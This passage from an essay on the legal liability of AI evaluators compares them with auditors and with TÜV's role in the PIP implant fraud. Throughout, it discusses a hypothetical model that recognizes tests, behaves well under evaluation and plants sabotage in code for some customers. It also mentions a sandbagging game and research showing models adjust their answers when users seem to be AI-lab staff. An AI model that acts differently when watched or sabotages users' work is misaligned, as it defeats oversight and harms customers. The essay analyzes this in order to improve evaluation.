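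Full compensation has been much larger than the advances. In February 2023, Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* reported that 13 women were awarded between €7,000 and more than €37,000, with an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers. In what appears to be the latest award, a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Britain. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* reports that this court also thought TÜV should have noticed the mismatch between gel and implants. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

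### Same rule, different facts

French law generally makes anyone whose fault harms another person pay compensation, and someone outside a contract can base a claim on a breach of it. In Germany, however, a claimant needed a rule or contract intended to protect people like her, which was a serious obstacle until the 2020 ruling.

Courts in both countries had to follow *Schmitt* on what notified bodies must do. The bigger difference was over what TÜV had seen. The facts that the German court sent to Luxembourg included a statement that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. On those facts, TÜV had no evidence of a problem and no general duty to look for one. French courts, using the criminal investigation, found that its auditors had examined purchase orders containing evidence of the problem.

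Under this rule, an auditor that never opened the order book is therefore safer from liability than one that opened it and failed to add up the orders. The same rule would give AI evaluators an incentive to leave transcripts unread. The Aix court avoided this problem by requiring the auditor to open the book, but EU law at the time did not clearly support that requirement.

### Compulsory unannounced audits

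The EU dealt with the gap mainly by changing the rules. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. *Schmitt* then made it unclear whether such audits were necessary, as Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* noted.

The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted seven weeks after *Schmitt* and applied from May 2021, requires checks that *Schmitt* had held notified bodies had no general duty to make. A notified body that audits a manufacturer's quality system must visit without warning at least once every five years, on a plan it keeps secret from the manufacturer, and test a sample from production. For the highest-risk devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products.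 PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so this rule would have required at least one unannounced visit during that time.

Regulation had clear advantages over lawsuits here. The old directive allowed unannounced visits, yet all eight visits described in *Schmitt* were announced. A certifier that surprises its clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor, and a rule that binds every certifier removes that risk. Certifiers also know in advance what a rule requires of them, whereas the French courts were still arguing about dates 13 years after the fraud came to light.

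The new rules did not help women who already had the implants, though. Legislators knew to require a check on quantities because they had seen this fraud. Legislators writing a similar list for AI today would have to guess which checks will matter, so they have another reason to include some unpredictable ones.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

PIP followed the rules when it expected an inspection, and a model may similarly behave well when it recognizes a test. The PIP case is a closer parallel when the developer, rather than the model, deceives the evaluator. An evaluator could check whether the computing power a developer used matches the work it disclosed, just as TÜV could have checked whether the amount of gel PIP bought matched the number of implants it made. The evaluator could also ask for the records without warning.

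It is weaker when the model does the deceiving, partly because an implant has an agreed composition. A laboratory can determine whether the gel inside matches the approved gel. If PIP had used the wrong gel in only half its implants, testing five at random would have caught it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). There is no equivalent test for whether a model is honest, and a model that plants faults only for certain customers could pass any number of tests that don't resemble those customers' work.

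PIP's employees needed someone to tell them that an audit was coming, but a model can recognize a test from its content, so keeping the date secret from the developer doesn't stop the model from recognizing the test. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence, but the threat of prison doesn't deter a model.

These differences matter most for causation. The French courts had no doubt that an unannounced visit would have exposed PIP, because the gel was in the factory. The blue team in the sandbagging game was wrong so often that no court could be as confident that a check on a model would have exposed deception.

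The French rulings would still help the customer in the invented example on one point, because the evaluator had read the model's remarks about being tested and could hardly claim not to have known about them. Its better argument would be that the remarks were weak evidence, whereas PIP had no innocent explanation for a year without gel purchases.

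## Who could sue an evaluator, and what they would have to prove

The women with PIP implants could sue under France's broad rule on fault. English and American courts are stricter, because they first ask whether the evaluator owed the particular claimant a duty at all. If it didn't, the claim fails even if the standard of care included a search for concealment. Whether there was a duty depends mainly on the claimant's relationship with the evaluator and on whether the harm was financial or physical.

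### The developer

Suppose the developer in the invented example pays the customer $60 million and then sues the evaluator for clearing the model. The developer hired the evaluator, so the evaluator clearly owed it a duty, but their contract may limit what the developer can recover. An evaluator charging $400,000 will probably want to cap its liability at about that sum. American courts generally enforce such caps between businesses for ordinary carelessness, but not for fraud or, in many states, gross negligence. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a cap on liability for financial harm caused by carelessness only if the cap is reasonable. Courts usually accept one that two well-advised companies negotiated.

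A developer that lied to the evaluator would have a harder time recovering damages. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court considered the collapse of Refco, a brokerage whose executives had hidden large losses. A trustee acting for Refco's creditors sued the auditor KPMG and other advisers, alleging that they had missed the fraud or helped with it. The court held, four to three, that the executives' fraud counted as the company's own, and that a wrongdoer can't recover from someone who failed to stop it. It refused to make an exception for careless auditors. The company could escape the rule only if the executives had totally abandoned its interests, for instance by stealing from it. Fraud that makes a company look healthier and brings in money doesn't meet that test.

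Other courts have been more favorable to clients. New Jersey's Supreme Court let a similar claim against KPMG proceed in 2006, and this defense failed for PwC in the Colonial case. But in New York, a developer that hid an incident from its evaluator would almost certainly lose, even if the evaluator did nothing to look for it.

### Whether a model's deception counts as the developer's

*Kirschner* is about people, so if the model deceived the evaluator and nobody at the developer knew, the evaluator would have to argue that the model's deception was legally the developer's own.

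That argument is weak at present. Courts treat a company as knowing what its agents know, and a model isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An instrument has no guilty knowledge that a court could attribute to its owner. Companies do have to answer for what their systems do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. But the tribunal found only that the airline had been careless, and *Kirschner* concerns dishonesty.

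It would also be somewhat odd for an evaluator to use the model's deception as a defense if the developer hired the evaluator to look for that deception. It would be fairer to reduce the developer's damages for its own carelessness in training and testing the model. If a court held the developer 70% responsible, the evaluator would owe at most $18 million of the $60 million, before any cap.

The position would change if courts began to treat models as agents. The developer would argue that a model that sabotages customers has abandoned the developer's interests. The evaluator would reply that the concealment got the model released and earned the developer money, and under *Kirschner* that reply might succeed. The position would also change if one engineer kept quiet about knowing that the model recognized the tests. A court could then attribute the engineer's knowledge to the developer without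 deciding whether models are agents.

### Customers who lost money

The customer has no contract with the evaluator, and courts have worried for almost a century about letting such people sue. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a New York Court of Appeals case, a rubber importer called Fred Stern & Co. had hired accountants to certify its balance sheet. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders, but without knowing which lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent.

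The audit was poor. A Stern employee had added $706,843.07 of invented sales to the ledger in his handwriting, and nobody checked the 17 invoices behind them, which had no shipping numbers. The accountants also found errors of about $304,000 in an inventory of $347,000, and learned that the company had pledged the same customer debts to several banks. They corrected the inventory, accepted an explanation for the pledges and certified the accounts. A jury awarded $187,576.32 to a lender that had relied on a copy of the certified accounts.

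Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but ruled that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers owed the buyer a duty of care because they had been hired to inform that buyer.

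AI evaluators have more reason than accountants to fear liability to an indeterminate class, because thousands of businesses may use the same model at once. If 1,000 of them each lost $1 million to the same hidden behavior, a $400,000 evaluation could lead to $1 billion in claims.

EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes a passage in which Cardozo confined liability for an "honest blunder" to the parties to the contract. But accountants still owed lenders a duty not to commit fraud, which included pretending to know something they didn't. An evaluator that reported running a test it had skipped could therefore be liable to customers it had never heard of.

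### Bily v. Arthur Young

California's rule is slightly more generous to plaintiffs than the one in *Ultramares*. Osborne Computer Corporation made the first portable personal computer for the mass market and went bankrupt in 1983. Its auditor, Arthur Young, had issued a clean opinion on accounts that showed a profit of $69,000 for 1982. The investors' expert estimated that the company had actually lost more than $3 million, and listed over 40 failings in the audit. One of Arthur Young's own senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended a letter to the board about weak controls, but the auditor's superiors did not send one.

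A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court took it away. The court separated careless work from careless statements:

- Only the client can sue because the auditor did the audit carelessly.
- Someone else can sue over a careless false statement in the report, if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction or type of transaction.
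- Anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable can sue for fraud.

The rule on careless statements comes from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit to get a $50,000 loan, the auditor owes a duty to the lender, even if nobody has named the lender yet. But an auditor that does a routine annual audit owes lenders no such duty, even though it knows that lenders often read such audits.

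The court gave three main reasons. An auditor plays a secondary role in accounts that the client writes and controls, so the auditor could face liability far out of proportion to its fault. Lenders and investors are usually sophisticated enough to protect themselves, for example by paying for their own audit. The court also doubted that wider liability would make audits much better, though neither side had given it data on this.

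The court's argument about fault applies well to AI evaluators. The court thought few audits would survive criticism in hindsight, even though auditors have hundreds of professional standards to follow, and AI evaluators have far fewer settled standards to point to. The argument about self-protection is less convincing. A large bank could insist on its own evaluation before buying an AI system, if the developer agreed, but a dental practice could not. The court also said that people who read audit reports are not like ordinary consumers.

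Courts can relax the rule for professionals with a bigger role. In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that the principal architects of a housing development owed a duty to its future homeowners, even though they did not make the final decisions on how to build it. An evaluator that helped a developer design its safeguards would resemble those architects more than an evaluator that only ran tests would.

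### What Bily does to a duty to search

*Bily* complicates the debate over standards of care. A duty to search for concealment concerns how the evaluator does its work, and in California only the developer could sue for financial loss caused by a breach of that duty. A customer would have to show that the report contained a false statement. The Osborne investors lost for this reason, since the jury found Arthur Young's audit careless but rejected their claim that the firm had made careless misstatements.

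The clean report in the invented example was literally true, so the customer's best argument is that it misled readers by omitting the model's remarks about being tested. Courts can treat a half-truth as a false statement. If the report had instead stated that the model did not sabotage code, the quality of the evaluator's search would matter. Under California law, a misstatement is careless if it was made without reasonable grounds for believing it, and an evaluator that never looked for sabotage would have no such grounds.

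The gap is widest when the developer lied. *Kirschner* would bar the developer's claim in New York, and *Ultramares* would bar the claims of most customers there. Even if legislators imposed a demanding duty to uncover developers' false statements, there might be nobody able to enforce it for purely financial losses.

### Caparo and the purpose of the report

English courts reach a similar result by asking what the report was for. In 1984, Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, and then took the company over. Caparo sued Fidelity's auditors, alleging that the audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when the company had really lost more than £400,000.

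In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed Caparo no duty when it bought shares in the company. A person who makes a careless statement is liable for financial loss only to a known recipient who relies on it for a specific purpose that the speaker knew about. The law requires company audits so that shareholders can exercise their rights together at the general meeting, not to help individuals decide what to buy. Caparo already owned some shares when it made many of its purchases, but the court said its complaint was about its decisions as a buyer.

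A customer that found the clean report on the developer's website would probably lose under all three cases. It would have a much stronger claim if the developer had told the evaluator that this customer wouldn't sign without a report, and the evaluator had sent the customer a copy. Sending the copy would help in New York, where courts would look for some dealings between the evaluator and the customer.

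Compulsory audits are harder to classify. The Illinois Act makes audit reports public but doesn't identify the readers it is meant to protect. Under a separate rule in Section 552 of the *Restatement*, people with a public duty to provide information can be liable to the whole class that the duty exists to benefit. A customer could argue that it belongs to that class. The auditor would reply that legislators meant the Act to address catastrophic risk, not a company's lost revenue.

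### Investors

People who buy shares in a developer after reading a clean report are in much the same position as Caparo and the Osborne investors. American securities law gives some of them a better claim. When a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement. As the California Supreme Court explained, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes accountants and other experts liable for false or misleading statements in any part of that filing they prepared or certified, if they agreed to be named as having done so.

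Under section 11, the expert has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Uncertainty over good practice in AI evaluation usually helps the evaluator, but would hurt it here because the evaluator has the burden of proof. The evaluator can avoid this risk by refusing consent, and its liability can't exceed the shares' public offering price.

### People who are physically hurt

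Claims for physical injury are more likely to succeed. Suppose the customer in the invented example makes insulin pumps, and the faults that the model planted in the pumps' software injure a patient who has never heard of the evaluator.

In the United States, the patient would probably rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to anyone who undertakes a service for someone else and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third persons or their property. Such a person is liable for physical harm caused by a lack of reasonable care if at least one of these is true:

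- **The carelessness increased the risk.** Missing a fault usually leaves the risk where it was. The patient would need to show something more, such as the developer canceling its own tests because an evaluator was coming.
- **The evaluator took over a duty that the developer owed to the third person.** Most evaluators add to a developer's testing and don't replace it.
- **The developer or the injured person relied on the evaluator's work.** The patient didn't, but the developer may have released the model because of the clean report.

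Section 324A covers free services as well as paid ones, so METR's policy of not charging would not protect it. Plaintiffs may have more trouble showing that an evaluator should have recognized its services as necessary to protect others. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court rejected claims against Dow Chemical by women with silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicone for a related company that made implants, but the court did not think Dow Chemical should have recognized this fairly general research as necessary to protect future patients. On this reasoning, an evaluator that publishes a general study of how models behave would be safe, but one that tests a particular model for sabotage just before release is much more exposed.

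A court may also find a duty if the evaluator's name helped to sell the product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman bought shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal, slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day, and was badly hurt. She said that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The California Court of Appeal allowed her claim to proceed because Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit and should have used ordinary care before doing so. The court rejected Hearst's arguments that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion and that the seal promised nothing beyond a replacement or refund.

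However, the court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, because Hearst had claimed at most to have examined samples and could not know that every pair was sound. This reason is weaker for AI, since every copy of a model can be identical. It still applies in part, because a developer may update the model after the evaluation, and the same copy may behave differently for different users.

*Hanberry* applies only to endorsers. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend it to a magazine that had merely carried an advertisement. An evaluator looks a good deal like Hearst, the defendant in *Hanberry*, if it takes a fee and lets the developer put its name in marketing material, but not if it publishes a critical report on its own website.

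### A ship and an aircraft

Two English decisions about inspectors, three years apart, reached opposite results. The ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull in February 1986 while carrying cargo from South America to Italy. A surveyor from a classification society, an organization that checks whether ships are fit for sea, recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected to the cost, and the surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary repairs. It sank a week later with cargo worth more than $6 million. The law limited the shipowners' liability to about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest.

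In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the physical loss of the cargo, but held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, thought a duty would upset the international rules that divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, on which their insurance depends. He also pointed out that the society was a nonprofit that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. He feared that a duty would make it defensive or lead it to refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it. Lord Lloyd dissented because the cargo was on board and faced the same danger as the ship, and he thought the international rules had nothing to do with the surveyor's carelessness.

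In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector and an association of amateur flyers both owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when an aircraft crashed. The owner had built the aircraft from a kit. The inspector approved it and the association issued its certificate, although the propeller did not match the gearbox. Lord Justice Hobhouse said that *Marc Rich* had no relevance to cases of personal injury.

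*Perrett* is the closer case for the patient with the insulin pump. If a company sued over damaged property instead, METR could borrow Lord Steyn's points about nonprofits and defensive work, but not his argument from the international shipping rules, because AI has no equivalent. The evaluator's best answer to *Perrett* is that the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without a certificate, whereas a developer can usually release a model whatever an evaluator reports.

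Even an injured person can lose if the report never addressed the danger. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), British government scientists had tested well water in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic. A man who drank contaminated water said that their report had led the health authorities not to protect him, according to the summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The House of Lords rejected his claim. The report did not purport to certify that the water was safe to drink, and Tettenborn (2006) noted in *Duties of care*, on the day of the decision, that the court had treated the failure to test as a mere omission. An evaluator that measured only how well a model writes code could rely on *Sutradhar* if the model later turned out to engage in sabotage, but an evaluator that reported specifically on sabotage could not.

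### Government evaluators

The scientists in *Sutradhar* worked for a public body, and claims against such bodies are generally harder to win. Any duties these bodies have tend to be owed to the public, not to the businesses they inspect. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), the operators of a bungee jump complained that a safety inspector had carelessly demanded too much of them. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed them no duty. A court would probably reach the same result if a developer sued the UK AI Security Institute for carelessly raising a false alarm about a sound model.

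Customers would also struggle to win a claim against an evaluator. The buyers in *Reeman and Another v. Department of Transport and Others* (1997) lost money on a fishing boat because a government surveyor made an arithmetical error when assessing its stability for a safety certificate. The Court of Appeal rejected their claim because the certificate existed to keep people safe at sea, not to protect the boat's resale value.

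In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' carelessness, with exceptions. One covers misrepresentation, which would defeat most claims that a customer relied on a mistaken report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another covers decisions that involve policy judgment, which may include how to test a new kind of model. This second exception does not apply where a rule specifies exactly what officials must do. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim for a child who caught polio from a vaccine, because his family alleged that regulators had licensed it without the safety data the rules required. A statute that listed compulsory checks for government evaluators would therefore make them easier to sue than one that left the checks to their judgment.

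### Disclaimers

A liability cap in the evaluator's contract with the developer doesn't bind a customer or a patient, who never agreed to it, but a notice in the report can still protect the evaluator. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, but the bank was not liable because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". An evaluator could similarly state that only the developer may rely on its report. English courts can disregard such a notice if it is unreasonable, and no notice can exclude liability for carelessly causing death or personal injury.

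Disclaimers are therefore most useful against customers with financial losses, who already have the weakest claims.

### Whether anyone would have acted

A claimant who establishes a duty and a breach must still prove causation. On the figures used earlier, two competent checks would have had a 51% chance of exposing the sabotage. Exposing it would have prevented the harm only if someone had acted on the finding, and there is now some evidence on how often developers act on such findings.

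The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published since March 2023. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or developers. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record that the company had taken a specific and proportionate measure, such as changing the model or restricting access, and attributed it to the finding. They also looked for policymakers' responses to a wider group of 211 adverse findings and found 40 responses, only one of which was binding.

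The study's 14% figure is a minimum for how often developers respond to what evaluators tell them, because it counts only public responses. Companies may fix problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator. A court would also have the developer's own emails, which are much better evidence of what it would have done about this finding. But a claimant without such emails can't assume that the developer would have acted.

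The effect depends on who had to act:

| Claimant | Who had to act on the finding | Chance of preventing the loss if developers act half the time | Chance if they act 14% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer that would not have bought without a clean report | The customer | 51% | 51% |
| Customer that would have bought anyway | The developer | 26% | 7% |
| Patient injured by the pump | The developer | 26% | 7% |

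A customer that insisted on a clean report can show what it would have done without one, so it can narrowly pass the usual 50% test. The patient, whom courts are readiest to protect, does worst on this test because other people made every relevant decision. The pump maker might have refused to use the model if it had known of the deception, and proof that it would have refused would raise the patient's figure to 51% as well.

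English law requires less proof when a financial loss depended on what someone else would have done. Under *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a claimant must prove what it would have done itself, but needs to show only a real chance that a third party would have acted, and the court reduces the damages in proportion to that chance. If a court found that the checks would probably have exposed the sabotage, and that there was a 50% chance the developer would then have delayed the release, the customer could recover $30 million of its $60 million loss.

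The response rate affects breach too. At 14%, the first check in the earlier Hand formula example costs $100,000 but is worth only about $50,000, down from $180,000. Evaluators would thus have to take less care when a developer has a record of ignoring evaluators, which seems perverse. Publishing the findings avoids much of the problem, since customers can then protect themselves even if the developer does nothing.

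### Losses outside the evaluator's task

The loss must also be of a kind that the evaluator's duty was meant to prevent. The usual illustration is a mountaineer whose doctor carelessly tells him that his bad knee is fit for a climb. He goes, and an avalanche injures him. He would have stayed at home if the doctor had been careful, but the doctor isn't liable, because advice about a knee doesn't cover the risk of an avalanche.

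The UK Supreme Court applied this idea to auditors in *Manchester Building Society v. Grant Thornton* (2021). The society, a mortgage lender, had bought interest-rate swaps, contracts that protected it against changes in interest rates. Grant Thornton carelessly told the society it could use an accounting method that kept swings in the swaps' value from affecting its accounts. When the error was discovered in 2013, the society no longer appeared to have enough capital, and it had to close the swaps early at a cost of more than £32 million. The Supreme Court held Grant Thornton responsible for this loss, reversing the lower courts, because the society had wanted the advice to know whether it could afford to hold the swaps. The court halved the damages because the society had also been careless.

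A court would likewise ask why the developer commissioned the evaluation. If the purpose was to look for sabotage, the evaluator's duty covers losses from sabotage. Suppose, though, that $15 million of the customer's $60 million loss came from ordinary programming errors that an honest model would also have made. The customer would have lost that money even if the clean report had been correct, so the evaluator should owe at most $45 million. If the developer had commissioned only a test of coding ability, the evaluator would probably owe nothing for the sabotage.

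An evaluator can therefore do a lot to control who may sue it by agreeing in writing what the evaluation is for and who may rely on the report. Legislators could settle the same points for compulsory audits. If they want customers to be able to enforce a duty to search, they will have to say so expressly.

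## How each duty would change evaluators' work

No AI evaluator appears to have lost a lawsuit over a deception it missed, so any claim about how evaluators would respond to a new duty is a prediction. The best evidence comes from financial auditors. Their liability has risen and fallen at different times in different places, and researchers have studied how they responded.

### What auditors did when their liability changed

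In January 2008, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* made it harder for investors to bring class actions against outsiders involved in a company's fraud. *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*, by Brown and Heron, describes a comparison of auditors before and after the decision. Afterwards, auditors were more willing to take risky clients, charged them less, and issued fewer going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the next year. The share prices of companies audited by the four largest firms fell, which suggests that investors had valued the chance to sue.

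The financial crisis that began soon after the decision could explain the lower fees, but it can't easily explain the drop in warnings, because a crisis should produce more of them.

American states also differ in who may sue a careless auditor and how courts divide damages between defendants. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) finds that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to financially distressed clients in high-liability states than in low-liability ones. High-liability states may differ in other ways, so the paper also uses two sudden changes in auditors' liability to outsiders as a natural experiment.

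Auditors in China responded similarly when their firms reorganized as partnerships that exposed negligent auditors to unlimited liability. They issued more qualified opinions, limited their clients' manipulation of profits and charged higher fees.

An auditor that fears lawsuits can protect itself by issuing more going-concern warnings, without getting any better at telling which companies will fail. Most American companies that receive such a warning survive the following year, and close to half of the companies that go bankrupt never received one.

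*Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Mayberry, Park and Zhang, 2024) examined errors in the accounts themselves by counting restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. It studied the audit interference rule, which limits when an auditor can defend itself by blaming its client's negligence. The paper compared how accounts changed between 2000 and 2015 in states that adopted or rejected the rule with how they changed elsewhere.

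Where states rejected the rule and clients became more liable, restatements fell and clients paid higher audit fees, according to a summary by Temple University (2025). Where states adopted the rule and auditors became more liable, restatements did not change significantly. This suggests that a law aimed at hidden misbehavior may achieve more by making the developer liable than the evaluator, though it doesn't prove that auditor liability had no effect. A developer at risk of a large judgment also has a reason to pay for a better evaluation.

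### Inspections and the Wirecard reforms

Auditors still do a lot of poor work, despite lawsuits, detailed standards and a dedicated regulator. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For the US firms of the Big Four, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. In these deficient audits, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. The PCAOB picks many risky audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, a legal duty to look for fraud evidently doesn't ensure that every auditor collects the evidence it needs.

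Germany raised auditors' liability after Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. About €1.9 billion that Wirecard had reported as cash probably never existed, and the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. Since 2021, Germany's Commercial Code has set these limits on what an auditor can owe for one audit:

| Company audited | Old limit for carelessness | New limit for ordinary carelessness | New limit for gross negligence |
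|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on a stock exchange | €4 million | €16 million | None |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Most others | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

The new limit for a listed company is less than 1% of Wirecard's missing cash. An auditor's expected cost from ordinary carelessness is therefore still small compared with the damage, and the main deterrent is unlimited liability for gross negligence. The same law also tightened the rules on changing auditors and on selling consulting services to audit clients, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the higher limits.

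Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. The ban was the heavier penalty, since the fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, and an evaluator with only a few clients would fear a ban even more.

### Predictions for a much smaller field

Auditors issue more warnings when their liability rises, and AI evaluators probably would too, since adding a sentence to a report takes almost no effort. Auditors also adjust their fees to risk, but evaluators are less able to do this, partly because some don't charge. Large audit firms have thousands of clients, most of which must have an audit by law, while evaluators have a handful of potential clients and most evaluations are voluntary. An evaluator that turns away one leading developer may lose a quarter of its market.

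On that basis, these are the most likely responses to each duty:

| Duty | Tests | Access | Reports | Fees and clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable procedures | Standard tests, repeated on each model | Enough to run those tests | A list of what the evaluator ran | Little change |
| Active search | More varied and realistic tests, with a record of why the search stopped | Pressure for model internals, records and interviews | More qualifications and some false alarms | Higher fees, and reluctance to work for secretive developers |
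| Warning signs | Standard tests until something looks wrong | Further requests after a warning sign | Modest claims with more disclosure | Low initial fees and occasional expensive follow-ups |
| Strict liability | Whatever most cheaply reduces payouts | Refusal of jobs without deep access | Few clean reports | Much higher fees, and some evaluators leave |

### Checklists under a procedures duty

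If courts ask only whether an evaluator competently ran the accepted tests, evaluators will want a written list of them. A good list would prevent some careless work and make reports easier to compare. But an evaluator would have little reason to try an unfamiliar test, because skipping it would not breach the duty, while running it badly might.

Developers might welcome this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are large AI developers, says that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. One of the three functions it gives assessors is confirmation, or checking how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Confirmation can catch bad reasoning, but it uses the developer's framework, so an evaluator that did nothing else might miss the same things the developer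 missed.

Fixed tests are especially weak against models that respond to their surroundings. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote that they recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly. A checklist that always presented the tester as a researcher could therefore make a model look slightly better than it is, with no sign of this in the transcript.

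Someone could add varied user identities to the list, but the list would always be behind the latest research. The evidence that evaluators would stick to the list is indirect. New York City's narrow audit requirement for hiring tools seems to have had little effect on employers, although that law applied to employers and did not set a standard of care for auditors.

### Defensive reports under a search duty

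A search duty would probably produce more qualified reports, because even a careful evaluator would fear being judged with hindsight.

Suppose an evaluator has run one check with a 30% chance of exposing hidden behavior and found nothing, which leaves a 1.4% chance that the model is hiding something. If it is, the loss will be $60 million. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that a court would then wrongly blame the evaluator. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.) The expected cost of issuing a clean report is

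0.014 × 0.2 × $60 million = $168,000

The evaluator will qualify its report after a search that found nothing, even if doing so annoys the developer and costs the evaluator $100,000 in future work. Most developers with honest models would get the same qualification, so readers would learn little from it.

But if good records of the search cut the chance that a court would wrongly blame the evaluator to one in 20, a clean report would cost the evaluator only $42,000, and the evaluator would issue it. A search duty is therefore much less likely to produce defensive reports if a standard explains what the evaluator must document and when it may stop searching.

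Some extra caution would be useful if the qualifications were specific to the model. Evaluators might still raise too many false alarms, because delaying a sound model harms the developer, but harms the evaluator only if the developer stops hiring it.

The third view would also encourage defensive wording, but it would lead to less extra testing. Auditors' experience provides little evidence on whether evaluators would also avoid looking for warning signs, because auditing standards require a good deal of work before any sign appears.

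### Insurance

Evaluators can buy professional liability insurance, which covers claims that they did their work badly. Its usefulness would depend on the duty, because these policies normally cover carelessness but often exclude guarantees and liability that the insured accepted by contract. If an evaluator guaranteed that a model was free of sabotage and was wrong, its insurer might not pay.

The policy usually has to be in force when someone makes the claim, not just when the evaluator did the work. A deception may stay hidden for years, so an evaluator that shuts down or changes insurers would need to buy extra cover for its old reports.

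Insurance policies that exclude AI are another obstacle. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for professional and other liability policies that is broad enough to remove cover for most claims connected with AI. Because an evaluator's whole business is connected with AI, a policy with that clause would be nearly worthless to an evaluator. Some insurers do cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and the startup Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. But those products mainly protect businesses that sell or use AI, and would not normally pay damages that an evaluator owed for missing a deception.

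A small evaluator could plausibly buy insurance with a limit of a few million dollars. On the figures above, the insurer would expect to pay about $14,000 per job in claims on a $5 million policy, before its expenses and profit. That is affordable on a $400,000 fee, but it would leave the evaluator exposed to the other $55 million. Full cover would cost at least $168,000, or 42% of the fee. In 2008, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, estimated that lawsuits cost those firms about 15% of their revenue.

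Insurers would also have trouble estimating the risk, and many claims might arrive together, because if a popular test has a flaw, every evaluator that used it may have missed the same deception. Insurers would therefore probably insist on a list of procedures, which could push evaluators back toward checklists even under a search duty.

### Evaluators leaving or merging

Audit firms have long argued that heavier liability would make them refuse risky clients. The Stoneridge results partly support this, since auditors took more risky clients when their exposure fell. But *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) describes theoretical work by the accounting researchers Laux and Newman, who point out that a company can pay its auditor more for taking on the risk. The company benefits because a credible audit lets it raise money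 more cheaply. Rejections therefore don't have to rise as much as audit firms predict.

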